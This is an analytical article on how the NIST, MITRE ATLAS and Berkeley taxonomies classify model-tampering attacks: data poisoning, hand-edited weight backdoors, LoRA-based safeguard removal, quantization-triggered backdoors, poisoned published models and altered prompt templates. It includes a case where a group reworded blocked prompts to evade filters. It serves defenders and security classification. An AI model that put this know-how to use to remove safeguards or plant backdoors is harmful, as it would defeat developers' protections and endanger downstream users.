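# How NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS classify fine-tuning and model-tampering attacks

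## The early division between training attacks and probing attacks, and four cases that test it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Such systems include spam filters that learn from their users' mail, and chatbots. An attacker can interfere with what a system learns, or wait until it has finished learning and then look for its mistakes. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, used this division in a classification of attacks published in 2006, and other researchers adopted it.

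Security staff today are more likely to read about such attacks in one of three public catalogs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of how adversaries attack AI systems. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes lists of the main risks to applications. Between 2019 and 2026, all three added entries for attacks in which someone alters an existing model by training it further or changing its internal numbers directly. The Berkeley group designed its scheme with other attackers in mind, and it fits some of these newer attacks much better than others.

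### The three axes

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) discusses programs that sort things into classes. Its running example is an intrusion detection system, which labels each event in network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. A learning algorithm uses labeled examples to find a rule that predicts their labels well, and the program then applies that rule to new events. Many such programs retrain at intervals on fresh data, which gives outsiders an opening because they produce some of that data. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) restates the scheme and illustrates it with spam filters.

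The scheme classifies every attack on three axes, of which *influence* matters most here. The 2006 definition reads: "Causative attacks alter the training process through influence over the training data." The 2010 version reads: "Causative attacks influence learning with control over training data." In both definitions, the attacker acts through the training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and probes the finished classifier, or analyses it offline, to find inputs that it gets wrong.

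A spammer can make a causative attack on a filter that will soon retrain on recent mail. The spammer sends harmless messages that contain the words of an upcoming advertisement in a different order. A filter that only counts single words cannot distinguish these messages from the advertisement, so after retraining it lets the advertisement through. In an exploratory attack, the spammer leaves the filter unchanged and swaps telltale words for rarer synonyms until a message gets past it.

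The *security violation* axis classifies attacks by what goes wrong. In an integrity attack, harmful items pass as harmless, as both spammers' advertisements do. In an availability attack, the system makes so many errors that it becomes unusable, usually because it blocks legitimate items. A dishonest trader might send a competitor spam full of ordinary business words, so that the competitor's filter learns to discard real orders. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that such attacks are practical in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, where they made the open-source filter SpamBayes useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, later added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner. A spam filter, for example, might reveal hints about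 which words appear in a user's mail.

The Berkeley group treated *specificity* as a continuous spectrum from targeted to indiscriminate. A spammer who wants to deliver one particular advertisement makes a targeted attack, while a spammer who has dozens of variants and is content if any of them arrives is near the indiscriminate end. Because the axes are independent, the 2010 paper counts at least eight classes of attack.

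That paper also presents the scheme as a game, which specifies what an attacker can change more precisely than the definitions do. The defender moves first and chooses a learning algorithm, H. The attacker then chooses one procedure for tampering with the training data and another for choosing test inputs. Training on the dataset X produces the classifier f = H(X). The attacker, who may know X and f, produces a set of test inputs, and the total cost is the sum of the costs of f's errors on them. The exploratory game is the same except that the attacker cannot influence X. In both versions, only H produces f, and the attacker cannot edit f directly. An attacker who wants a different f has to change X, which is why Huang and colleagues describe the attacker's influence on f as indirect.

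The division was useful because the two kinds of attack call for different defences, and a defender who mislabels an attack will spend effort on the wrong one. To counter causative attacks, defenders can vet the training data. Barreno and colleagues tested a defence that trains small filters with and without each new message and rejects messages that lower accuracy. It caught every email in an attack that stuffed messages with a whole dictionary of words. It did much worse against attacks aimed at a single future message, catching between 7% and 25% of the attack emails depending on how much of that message the attacker had guessed. For exploratory attacks, the advice was to keep the features secret and limit the feedback that a prober can collect.

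The usual causative attack is commonly called data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a study of one standard type of classifier, uses "poisoning" only for causative attacks that inject specially crafted points into the training data. It adds that an attacker usually cannot access the existing database and has to contribute new data instead. The attacker in the early literature is an outsider who supplies data to someone else's learner.

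### What an attacker can change in a modern model

A language model is a long calculation that usually contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then determine how the model turns an input into an output. In practice, the finished model is a file of weights plus standard software to run it, so anyone who can write to the file can change what the model does.

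The usual way to change a trained model is to fine-tune it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, defines fine-tuning as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. A company might fine-tune a general model on its own customer letters. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse certain requests.

Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this by training a small add-on. For a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as W, and the model then calculates with W + BA. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in W. They are saved in a small file, called an adapter, which people can share separately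 and load on top of the original model.

Someone can also edit a model's weights directly, with no training and no examples. The clearest early demonstration is *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021). A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a chosen trigger, and then does what the attacker wants. For instance, a face recognition system might misidentify anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses. Earlier researchers had installed backdoors by poisoning the training data or the training code. Hong and colleagues instead changed the weights by hand, without access to the training data. Across four image datasets and four network designs, the backdoors worked at least 96% of the time, and the models lost only about 3% of their accuracy on normal images. These were image classifiers, far smaller than current language models,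 so the percentages may not carry over. Hong and colleagues also argue that a backdoor is an objective and poisoning is only one way to achieve it, and this distinction does apply to language models.

Safeguard removal changes a model so that it stops refusing what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaking, which is an exploratory attack, instead uses prompts to get around the refusals without changing the model. Removal has turned out to be cheap. In experiments summarised in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), one group used LoRA to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing, and another removed the protections of a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so this can happen by accident.

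The Llama experiment was possible because Llama 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. This kind of modification is now common outside laboratories. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues also think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

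### Four cases

Four examples cover most of the ground between the early attacker and these newer ones.

1. *Poisoned data.* An outsider slips bad examples into the set on which a company fine-tunes its model.
2. *Published model.* An outsider alters a model's weights and publishes the result, and a company downloads it.
3. *Fine-tuning service.* A customer uses a provider's fine-tuning service to strip a model's refusals.
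4. *Downloaded weights.* Someone strips the refusals from an open-weight model on their own machine.

The poisoned data case fits the scheme. The outsider influences the training data, the company trains on it, and the company's own training run produces the altered behaviour, as in the causative game. If the aim is a backdoor, the attack compromises integrity and lies towards the targeted end of the specificity axis. The 2010 paper covers only two-way classification and leaves other outputs, such as those of language models, to future work, but this doesn't change how the attack is classified. The threat applies to newer models too. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites attacks that planted backdoors by injecting very little text into fine-tuning data and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The old advice also still applies, because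 the bad examples are in the company's dataset and the company can search for them.

The published model case is harder to classify. The victim may do no training, or may train only on clean data. The outsider may have fine-tuned the model on bad examples before publishing it, using a poisoned dataset that the victim never owned and will never see. The outsider may instead have edited the weights directly, without any dataset. Taken literally, the 2006 and 2010 definitions do not count such an edit as causative. It is hardly exploratory either, since exploratory attacks exploit a model without changing it. The 2006 paper also describes, more loosely, an adversary with "some measure of control over the training of the learner", and whether that phrase covers edited weights is a separate dispute.

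A company that downloads the model will find nothing by vetting its own data. It needs to know where the file came from and what the weights do, and the latter is hard to check. The 2026 survey notes that a safer file format can stop malicious code from running when someone opens a model, but does not address malicious behaviour in the model itself. Hong and colleagues doubt that a complete defence against hand-edited backdoors exists, and suggest that whoever trains a model for others should supply a mathematical proof that the training was honest. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many parties, which makes it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor and harder to establish who did it.

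The fine-tuning service fits the definition in that the customer controls the training data and the training changes the model. However, the customer controls *all* of the fine-tuning data, at the provider's invitation, whereas the early papers mostly examine how large a share an attacker needs. Barreno and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a learner which may err at most a fraction ε of the time cannot in general succeed once the attacker controls ε/(1 + ε) of its examples, which is about 9% for an error rate of 10%. They remark that if the attacker had arbitrary control over all the data, it is difficult to see how the learner could learn anything useful. In fine-tuning, the learner learns exactly what the customer wants, and the provider has no honest majority of examples in the job against which to compare the bad ones.

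The 2006 paper does analyse a simple detector whose retraining data come entirely from the attacker, so its theory covers at least one case of total control. But that attacker is pushing the detector towards a mistake its owner wants to avoid, and the owner is not selling access to the training process. Huang and colleagues came closest to describing an attacker who is a paying customer. In a footnote, they observe that many users of a web-based mail service may be malicious and may mislabel messages on purpose, which they call a type of insider threat and leave to future work. The provider of a fine-tuning service is in a similar position, though it can still inspect the uploaded examples, test the resulting model, or close the account.

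In the downloaded weights case, nobody keeps that control. A person who fine-tunes the model at home controls its training data, so the causative label literally applies, though it no longer does if the same person edits the weights directly instead. But the game needs two players, and here one person chooses the algorithm, the data and the later inputs, on a machine that no one else operates. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues reserved the word "attack" for attacks on a learner, as opposed to intrusions into a computer system, and the only learner in this case belongs to the supposed attacker. The developer's own copy works as it did before, and it is contested whether anyone is a victim in the security sense.

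According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, developers can no longer observe how people use a model once its weights are public, and one maliciously modified version can reach many users. They add that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Vetting data and withholding information offer little protection here, because the developer never sees the fine-tuning data and has already released the information. The remaining defences have to be applied before release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the original training data or training the model to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues expect the anti-tampering methods at best to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

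Fine-tuning through a service and fine-tuning downloaded weights can therefore produce the same model by the same kind of training, and both get the same label on the influence axis, although only the service has a provider who could have stopped it. If the person at home uploads the stripped model for others, the case closely resembles that of the published model, except that those who download it may know what they are getting. The influence axis records control over training data, but not who owns the model, who agreed to the change, or who runs the result. NIST, MITRE and OWASP all wrote their catalogs later, when fine-tuning services and open-weight models were already in use or soon would be. The remaining question is whether those catalogs resolve these problems or only name the attacks that cause them.

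## NIST's scheme, which sorts attacks by stage, goal and attacker capability

Of the three catalogs, NIST's stays closest to the Berkeley scheme. NIST still sorts attacks by when they happen and what they damage, but it also sorts them by what the attacker can control. It calls the ability to change a model's weights "model control". On this view, the old scheme can keep its basic structure and needs only more entries to cover attacks on weights.

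NIST developed its scheme over three documents: a 2019 draft, a January 2024 edition and a March 2025 revision. All three are voluntary references for people who build, study or oversee AI systems.

### The 2019 draft and "logic corruption"

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) condensed more than a dozen surveys of the field into one set of terms. Four of its five authors worked for MITRE, which now maintains ATLAS. It divides attacks into a training phase and a testing phase, which includes all use of the finished model. It also links these phases to the Berkeley terms. Poisoning, the main kind of attack on training, is "also known as Causative Attacks", and attacks in the testing phase are "also known as Exploratory Attacks". Its main sources were five surveys from 2018, but it also cites the Berkeley papers of 2006, 2010 and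 2011.

The phases do not match the Berkeley terms exactly, because Tabassi and colleagues sorted attacks by when they take place, while the Berkeley influence axis sorts them by whether they change the learner. For example, the draft's training phase includes data access attacks, in which someone steals training data, builds a substitute model from it and tests attacks on that model. The theft does not change what the original system learns, so it is not causative by the Berkeley definition.

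Their idea of poisoning is also broader, since it includes changes to the model as well as the data. A poisoner can add examples, change the labels or contents of existing ones, or carry out *logic corruption*, in which the attacker can "tamper with the ML algorithm and thereby alter the learning process and model itself". In the Berkeley formula f = H(X), the attacker could influence only the dataset X, and logic corruption adds the learning algorithm H.

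The draft is less clear about whether the attacker can also reach the trained model, f. Its definition of logic corruption does not cover someone who edits the weights of a finished model, because that leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. Elsewhere, the draft describes logic corruption more loosely as a direct change to the model, which would cover this case. The glossary defines poisoning as injecting bad examples, and only then adds that the term "alternately" includes tampering with the algorithm. The draft lists two defences against poisoning, which are removing harmful examples from the training set and using statistical methods that bad examples distort less. Both work only if the problem is in the data. The draft has no entries for model poisoning, model control or supply-chain attacks.

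NIST withdrew the draft on March 8, 2023, the day it published a first version of the replacement.

### The 2024 edition: data, code and weights

The finished replacement, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The system is either predictive AI, such as a spam filter, or generative AI, such as a chatbot.

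This edition treats model poisoning as a training-time attack in which "the adversary controls the model and its parameters", the adjustable numbers that include its weights. In the chapter on predictive AI, an attacker with the matching capability, model control, can either create a trigger and insert it into the model or send malicious updates in federated learning. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. A dishonest participant can send any numbers, whether or not they came from training on bad examples.

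According to Vassilev and colleagues, model poisoning is most prevalent in federated learning and in supply-chain attacks, where a supplier of model technology may add malicious code to the model. Their chapter on generative AI divides supply-chain attacks into poisoning and deserialization vulnerabilities. Deserialization turns a saved file back into a running program, and if the file format is unsafe, this can run code that an attacker has hidden in the file. Such an attack exploits an ordinary software flaw and would work regardless of what the model had learned.

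Control over source code is a separate capability. An attacker who has it might alter the random number generator used in training or a third-party software library. NIST's three capabilities match the three parts of the Berkeley formula, with training data control corresponding to X, source code control to H, and model control to f. NIST does not draw this comparison, but it is a good argument for extending the old scheme. The Berkeley game already contained all three objects but let the attacker change only one, so NIST could open the other two to attack and keep the rest of the game as it was.

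By the 2025 edition, NIST had stopped using the Berkeley vocabulary. The 2024 and 2025 editions share a sentence on earlier classification frameworks, which in 2025 cites a 2018 history of the field by Biggio and Roli and a framework by Suciu and colleagues. The 2025 reference list omits the 2006 and 2010 Berkeley papers, and the glossary defines neither "causative" nor "exploratory". The 2025 edition credits its classes of poisoning to a framework by Cinà and colleagues.

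NIST's 2025 edition keeps much of the taxonomy that Huang and colleagues published in 2011. Its goals of availability, integrity and privacy are the same three security violations they listed. Their specificity axis remains in the contrast between targeted poisoning, which affects a few chosen inputs, and availability poisoning, which degrades the whole model. The 2025 edition also cites Nelson and colleagues for the Berkeley defence that rejects training messages which lower a filter's accuracy. It expands the defence's initials, RONI, as "Region of Non-Interest", although the 2019 draft used "Reject on Negative Impact".

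### The 2025 edition: model control through fine-tuning and open weights

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) revised the report under the same title, with new co-authors from the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security. NIST (2025) released the revision on March 24 and planned to update it every year, but its page for the report listed no newer edition as of mid-November 2026.

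NIST's taxonomy describes model poisoning somewhat inconsistently. The passage on stages of learning repeats the 2024 wording and places the attack in training. The section on model poisoning describes attempts to "directly modify the trained ML model", which suggests that training is over. The glossary defines model poisoning as a poisoning attack that works through model control, but its entry for poisoning attacks uses "model poisoning" to mean "modifying the training process itself". An edit to finished weights fits the description of modifying a trained model better than the descriptions that place the attack in training. There is a separate dispute over whether such an edit is really a training attack.

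NIST's 2025 edition lists four attacker capabilities for generative AI. An attacker may control training data, query the model, control outside resources such as web pages that the model reads while working, or control the model itself. Model control means the ability to change the model's parameters, "such as through public fine-tuning APIs or openly accessible model weights".

NIST's model control capability covers customers of fine-tuning services, who only supply examples, as well as attackers who can overwrite a model's weights directly. The two capabilities can overlap, because these customers also have training data control, which NIST's glossary defines as covering "some or all" of the data.

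According to NIST's capability list, an attacker can use model control for two kinds of attack on generative AI: model poisoning and *fine-tuning circumvention*. The glossary defines the second as "Fine-tuning to remove model refusal behaviour or other model-level safety interventions." This is the closest NIST comes to an entry for safeguard removal. Attackers can also use the same access for other goals. The report cites an attack that used fine-tuning to extract personal information from a model's original training data.

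### Supply-chain attacks

The glossary has no entry for supply-chain attacks. The chapter on predictive AI describes cases in which suppliers provide models or components "poisoned with malicious code". One example, the Dropout Attack, manipulates a training program's randomness so that the model does badly on chosen classes. The chapter on generative AI covers models that are themselves malicious, as in the published model case.

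The 2025 edition drops the section on deserialization. It notes that AI inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software supply chains, but covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learning systems. This puts the emphasis on model weights. Vassilev and colleagues point out that people can often audit open-source software for vulnerabilities, but may not be able to do the same with a model's weights. They also cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by the downstream user and additional safety training.

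Researchers have built language models that appear benign at full precision but become harmful after quantization, a common way to save memory by storing each weight with fewer digits. The person who downloads such a model completes the attack by quantizing it to run on a smaller machine, which is a routine step. This attack fits NIST's general description of supply-chain poisoning, although NIST discusses it in a separate passage of its report and gives it no identifier.

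For defence, the report suggests scanning model files, inspecting the model for signs of a backdoor, and watching for triggers while the model runs. It also advises developers to treat a model as an untrusted component and limit the damage its outputs can do. This advice does not depend on finding the backdoor, which helps if detection is as hard as some of the cited theory suggests. Goldwasser and colleagues, for instance, describe backdoors that no inspection could detect, though it is not yet clear that such attacks are practical.

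### How the index numbers these attacks

The 2025 edition opens with an index that gives attacks identifiers beginning with "NISTAML". Vassilev said in a presentation on the new edition that the index allows precise references to attacks and defences, and should help companies build products that check compliance. NIST also expected it to make communication between practitioners more consistent.

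The index has one part for predictive AI and one for generative AI. Its main headings are availability (.01), integrity (.02), privacy (.03), misuse (.04) and supply chain (.05), with misuse appearing only in the generative part. Model poisoning appears in four places under three identifiers:

- NISTAML.011, under availability for predictive AI
- NISTAML.026, under integrity for predictive AI
- NISTAML.051, under supply chain for predictive AI
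- NISTAML.051 again, under supply chain for generative AI

NIST has several entries partly because the same kind of tampering can serve different goals. A dishonest participant in federated learning might ruin the shared model for everyone, which is an availability violation, or make it give wrong outputs for a few chosen inputs, which is an integrity violation. But entries with different goals can share an identifier. Data poisoning is .013 under both availability and integrity, and prompt injection is .018 under four headings.

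Availability, integrity, privacy and misuse describe what an attacker wants to achieve, whereas "supply chain" describes how the attack reaches its victim. A company that downloads a backdoored language model suffers an integrity violation through the supply chain. But the generative part of the index lists model poisoning only under supply chain, so recording the incident as .051 leaves out the integrity violation.

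Fine-tuning circumvention has no identifier. The report's diagram of attacks on generative AI lists it among attacks that enable misuse, but the index lists only prompt injection under that heading. The closest code is .04, the general code for misuse, which would not distinguish a customer who retrained the model from a user who wrote an adversarial prompt.

This may be an oversight. The index also omits the identifiers .016 and .017, which the body of the report assigns to forms of indirect prompt injection. In June 2025 NIST noted an error on page x, where the index begins, and deferred the correction to a future revision. Three of the four model poisoning entries are on that page, so the count could change. The misuse heading is on the next page.

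### Misuse and integrity

The 2024 edition named "abuse" as a type of attack specific to generative AI. The 2025 edition instead lists a goal called *misuse enablement*, which means getting around technical restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use. These restrictions include standing instructions the model receives before the user's text, and training that rewards the model for answers human raters prefer.

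An integrity violation forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce what the attacker wants. For example, an outsider might plant text on a web page so that a company's chatbot, when summarising the page for customers, recommends a fraudulent product. This exploits the customers' trust in the system to give them bad advice they did not ask for. It is misuse if a customer instead persuades the chatbot to give instructions that the company trained it to refuse. The customer then gets what they asked for, and any harm is likely to fall on other people.

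Misuse and integrity attacks can look alike to the company, since in both the chatbot does something the company tried to prevent. The main difference is that in misuse the attacker is often the system's main user, whereas in many integrity attacks that user is the victim. The Berkeley scheme has no obvious place for misuse, because its violations concern errors, lost service or leaked information. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may answer correctly, run reliably and reveal nothing confidential about its training.

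Vassilev and colleagues justify the new category on technical grounds. Developers define misuse differently, but the techniques for getting around their restrictions are often the same across models and kinds of misuse. NIST can therefore classify the techniques without deciding which uses a developer should forbid. The argument works well for fine-tuning, since someone can remove a model's refusals in much the same way whatever they were meant to prevent.

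NIST covers managing misuse in separate guidance, AI 800-1. The 2025 taxonomy cites it as an initial public draft that advises developers on the risks of misusing powerful models, including how to evaluate a model before deployment. The taxonomy does not address how organizations should decide whether to build or use such systems.

NIST's taxonomy classes *model extraction*, in which an attacker works out a model's parameters by sending it queries, as a privacy attack. In practice this recovers only part of a large model. One group obtained a single layer of some commercial language models and a measure of their internal size. A thief who breaks into a server and copies the weight file gets all the weights, but NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. The thief can then change the weights as freely as someone who downloaded an open-weight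 model, and the taxonomy's definition of model control applies to both.

### The four cases under the 2025 edition

NIST counts fine-tuning as part of the training stage and treats all poisoning as an attack on training. The four cases therefore differ little by stage, and NIST separates them mainly by attacker capability and goal.

| Case | Capability | Usual goal | Closest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
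| Poisoned data | Training data control | Integrity | Data poisoning (.013) or backdoor poisoning (.023) |
| Published model | Model control | Integrity | Model poisoning through the supply chain (.051) |
| Fine-tuning service | Model control | Misuse | Fine-tuning circumvention (no identifier) |
| Downloaded weights | Model control | Misuse | Fine-tuning circumvention (no identifier) |

The *poisoned data* case remains the easiest. An outsider may not have to approach the company. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and replace their contents. The company can protect itself by checking each download against a digital fingerprint that the publisher provides. The real poisoning incidents in the 2025 edition also follow the old pattern, since the three affected systems all kept learning from material that outsiders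 sent them. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, and the other incidents involved Gmail's spam filter and a malware classification service.

The outsider's goal can also be misuse, for example when they plant a backdoor phrase that makes the model answer any forbidden request. The report describes this possibility, and its diagram includes backdoor poisoning among the attacks that enable misuse. However, its index lists backdoor poisoning for generative AI only under integrity and privacy.

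NIST's scheme helps most with the *published model*. Under the Berkeley definitions, the attack's classification depended on whether the outsider changed the weights by training on bad examples or by editing them by hand. Under NIST's scheme, the outsider has model control either way, and the result is a maliciously designed model that reaches the company through its supply chain. This classification also helps the company choose the right defences, which are to check the model's origin and limit what it can do.

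Attacks through a *fine-tuning service* also fit clearly into NIST's scheme, which calls them fine-tuning circumvention. NIST has no section on defences against them, but several measures it suggests against harmful prompts would also work here. A provider can verify customers' identities, monitor what they do and ban those who break the rules.

NIST gives the *downloaded weights* case the same capability, goal and name, although the developer can take none of those measures. Vassilev and colleagues discuss filtering the training data before release and trying to make a trained model "unlearn" harmful material as responses to prompting attacks. They warn that attackers can recover supposedly unlearned information.

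Of NIST's five dimensions, only attacker knowledge tends to separate a person fine-tuning a model at home from a customer of a fine-tuning service. The person at home can read every weight, while the customer usually sees only the model's answers. Knowledge does not capture whether anyone else can intervene, and the index does not record attacker knowledge for fine-tuning attacks.

Two gaps remain when someone runs downloaded weights at home. If that person removes the refusals by editing the weights directly, they have model control and their goal is misuse, but the glossary's definition of fine-tuning circumvention does not apply because they have done no fine-tuning. The definition of misuse also depends on restrictions "imposed by the AI system's owner". The owner is plainly the provider when a customer uses a provider's service, but NIST does not specify whether the owner of a downloaded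 copy is the developer who trained the model or the person running it.

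## MITRE ATLAS's scheme, which sorts attacks by steps in an adversary's operation

ATLAS records what attackers do and groups those actions by the immediate aim each one serves, whereas NIST organizes its scheme around the learning system. Someone might alter a model to prepare an attack on the company that uses it, to keep access to a system they have already broken into, or to get a tool to use against someone else. ATLAS therefore lists the same act under more than one aim when attackers have more than one reason for it.

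### From the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix to ATLAS

MITRE and Microsoft launched ATLAS in 2020, according to *MITRE updates threat framework to address generative AI, large language model vulnerabilities* (Livesay, 2023). It was originally called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and was modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog of how intruders attack ordinary computer networks. In both catalogs, a *tactic* is an immediate aim, such as getting into a network, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. The matrix lists techniques in columns, one for each tactic.

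ATLAS still draws heavily on ATT&CK. In the July 2026 data file from MITRE (2026), 14 of the 16 tactics link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, the latter of which covers preparing an attack on a particular model. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say a separate catalog is needed because older cybersecurity models, though still essential, miss some attack paths that AI introduces.

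MITRE adds techniques partly by studying cases. In one round of this work, MITRE (2024) added four, including one for attackers who create a software package under a name that language models tend to invent. Since September 2025, every technique has also carried a label for the evidence behind it. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), *Feasible* means the technique has worked in research, *Demonstrated* means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and *Realized* means a real attacker has used it.

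The catalog has grown quickly. Livesay reported just over 50 tactics and techniques in November 2023. By September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and MITRE made further changes every month from January to July 2026. Many recent additions concern AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with other software.

The data file gives each entry's creation date and last-changed date, which help trace the history of the entries on model tampering, but these dates can be misleading. MITRE announced the technique for invented package names in September 2024, but the file dates it to March 2025. Most techniques also share a last-changed date of May 27, 2026, which suggests a bulk edit and is little help in working out when a particular sentence changed.

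### How ATLAS breaks up an operation

MITRE's case study of Storm-2139, a group that resold access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, has nine steps, each of which pairs a technique with a tactic. The group first wrote a tool to get around the service's safeguards, acquired infrastructure and set up a relay server, all of which MITRE classifies as Resource Development. The group then logged in with credentials that Microsoft's customers had exposed online (Initial Access) and used them to send prompts to the models (AI Model Access). It reworded blocked prompts until they passed the filters (Defense Evasion), and the group's own customers generated abusive images (AI Attack Staging). The last two steps are the harm to the people depicted and the financial harm to the Microsoft customers whose accounts the group used (Impact).

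A technique can belong to several tactics. MITRE lists Phishing under both Initial Access and Lateral Movement, because a deceptive email can get an intruder into an organization or help one already inside reach other systems. It lists Manipulate AI Model, its main entry for model tampering, under both AI Attack Staging and Persistence. An attacker may alter a model to prepare for a later attack, or leave an altered model behind to keep some influence after the victim has changed the passwords.

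ATLAS lists Manipulate AI Model in two columns under the same number, AML.T0018, so two analysts who disagree about the attacker's aim can still record the same technique. This repetition causes less trouble than the repetition in NIST's index, where model poisoning has three identifiers.

ATLAS does not sort attacks by stage of learning, as the Berkeley division between causative and exploratory attacks does. MITRE's description of AI Attack Staging includes both poisoning the target model, which is causative, and crafting deceptive inputs for it, which is exploratory. To help defenders choose their measures, ATLAS links each defence, or *mitigation*, to the techniques it counters and to phases of a system's life. For example, cleaning the training data belongs partly to data preparation, and checking users' identity belongs to deployment.

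### Manipulate AI Model

T0018 was originally called Backdoor ML Model, after one result of tampering, but its present name describes the act, whatever the result. The entry is dated May 2021 in the file, more than two years before NIST's 2024 edition, but MITRE last revised the text on July 31, 2026. The entry now covers changes to a model "artifact" (the file or files in which people store and share a model) and to anything bundled with it. It has four sub-techniques.

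*Poison AI Model* (T0018.000), also from May 2021, covers changes to a model's weights. MITRE says an adversary can make these changes by editing the weights directly, training on poisoned data, fine-tuning the model further, or interfering with its training in some other way. A backdoor edited in by hand, like the one from Hong and colleagues, therefore gets the same entry as one added through training. NIST also puts both under model poisoning, but it has to assign the attack to a stage of learning, and MITRE does not.

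*Modify AI Model Architecture* (T0018.001) has the same creation date. A model's architecture is the arrangement of calculations that use its weights. An attacker might remove a layer of these calculations, or add a small second network that changes the output when it detects certain inputs. The second network works as a backdoor even if the original weights all stay the same.

*Embed Malware* (T0018.002) covers ordinary malicious code hidden in a model file. MITRE created it on April 9, 2025, about two weeks after NIST removed its section on such attacks. MITRE has less reason than NIST to leave them out, because an attacker trying to get into a company doesn't care whether the method counts as machine learning.

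*Modify Prompt Construction Logic* (T0018.003) dates from July 31, 2026. Before a chatbot receives a user's message, software places it in a template, often with standing instructions. Some file formats store the template alongside the weights. An attacker who alters the template can add a hidden instruction to every conversation without changing any weights. The altered template works like a malicious prompt, but it reaches the victim in a model file and lasts as long as the victim uses that file. The technique fits neither half of the Berkeley division well, because the attacker changes the product the victim installs but not the learned function.

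MITRE labels one of the four sub-techniques, Embed Malware, as Realized and the other three as Demonstrated. According to MITRE's evidence, real attackers have hidden code in model files, while the support for poisoned weights comes from exercises and demonstrations. Real attacks using poisoned weights may have gone unrecorded, because MITRE can only record incidents that somebody has noticed and reported, and altered weights are harder to notice than malicious code.

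### Publishing a poisoned model and getting a victim to use it

ATLAS separates what the attacker does before anyone downloads the model from what happens when a victim adopts it, whereas NIST has one supply-chain entry for model poisoning.

The older part is AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010), dated May 2021 in the file. It comes under Initial Access and covers hardware, software, data and models that victims get from others. In a 2024 copy of the ATLAS data from MITRE, it is named ML Supply Chain Compromise, but the text of the main entry and the sub-technique on models is nearly the same. In both versions, the typical victim downloads an open-source model and fine-tunes it on a smaller private dataset. MITRE has extended the entry mainly by adding other routes, such as container registries (April 2024), which store software packaged with everything it needs to run, and tools for AI agents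 (March 2026).

MITRE created Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (T0115) on July 31, 2026, under Resource Development, with sub-techniques for datasets, models and agent tools. The models it covers may contain altered weights, a changed architecture or malicious code.

T0115 almost certainly replaced three separate entries. The 2024 copy refers to Publish Poisoned Datasets (T0019), and T0058 was its counterpart for models. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, reports that a February 2026 release added Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, which was probably T0104. All three numbers are missing from the July 2026 file, and T0115 has one sub-technique each for datasets, models and agent tools. The merger makes the catalog tidier, but anyone who recorded an incident under an old number now has to find the new one.

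Separating publication from compromise is useful because the first can happen without the second. If someone uploads a backdoored model and nobody downloads it, T0115 applies but T0010 does not. The separation also shows that different people can intervene. In July 2026 MITRE linked T0115 to several mitigations for sites that host models, such as testing submissions for backdoors before listing them.

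ATLAS also covers how attackers earn a victim's trust. In AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (T0111), from March 2026, they publish from accounts with a real history of legitimate projects and build up genuine downloads and recommendations. In an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109), they release a harmless version first and a malicious one once enough people depend on it. MITRE puts both techniques under Defense Evasion. Both matter for altered models because checking where a model came from works less well against an attacker who has spent months building a good reputation.

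### Where safeguard removal appears

ATLAS has no technique specifically for removing a model's safeguards. Safeguard removal appears in two entries that treat the model differently, and it also fits the definition of Poison AI Model.

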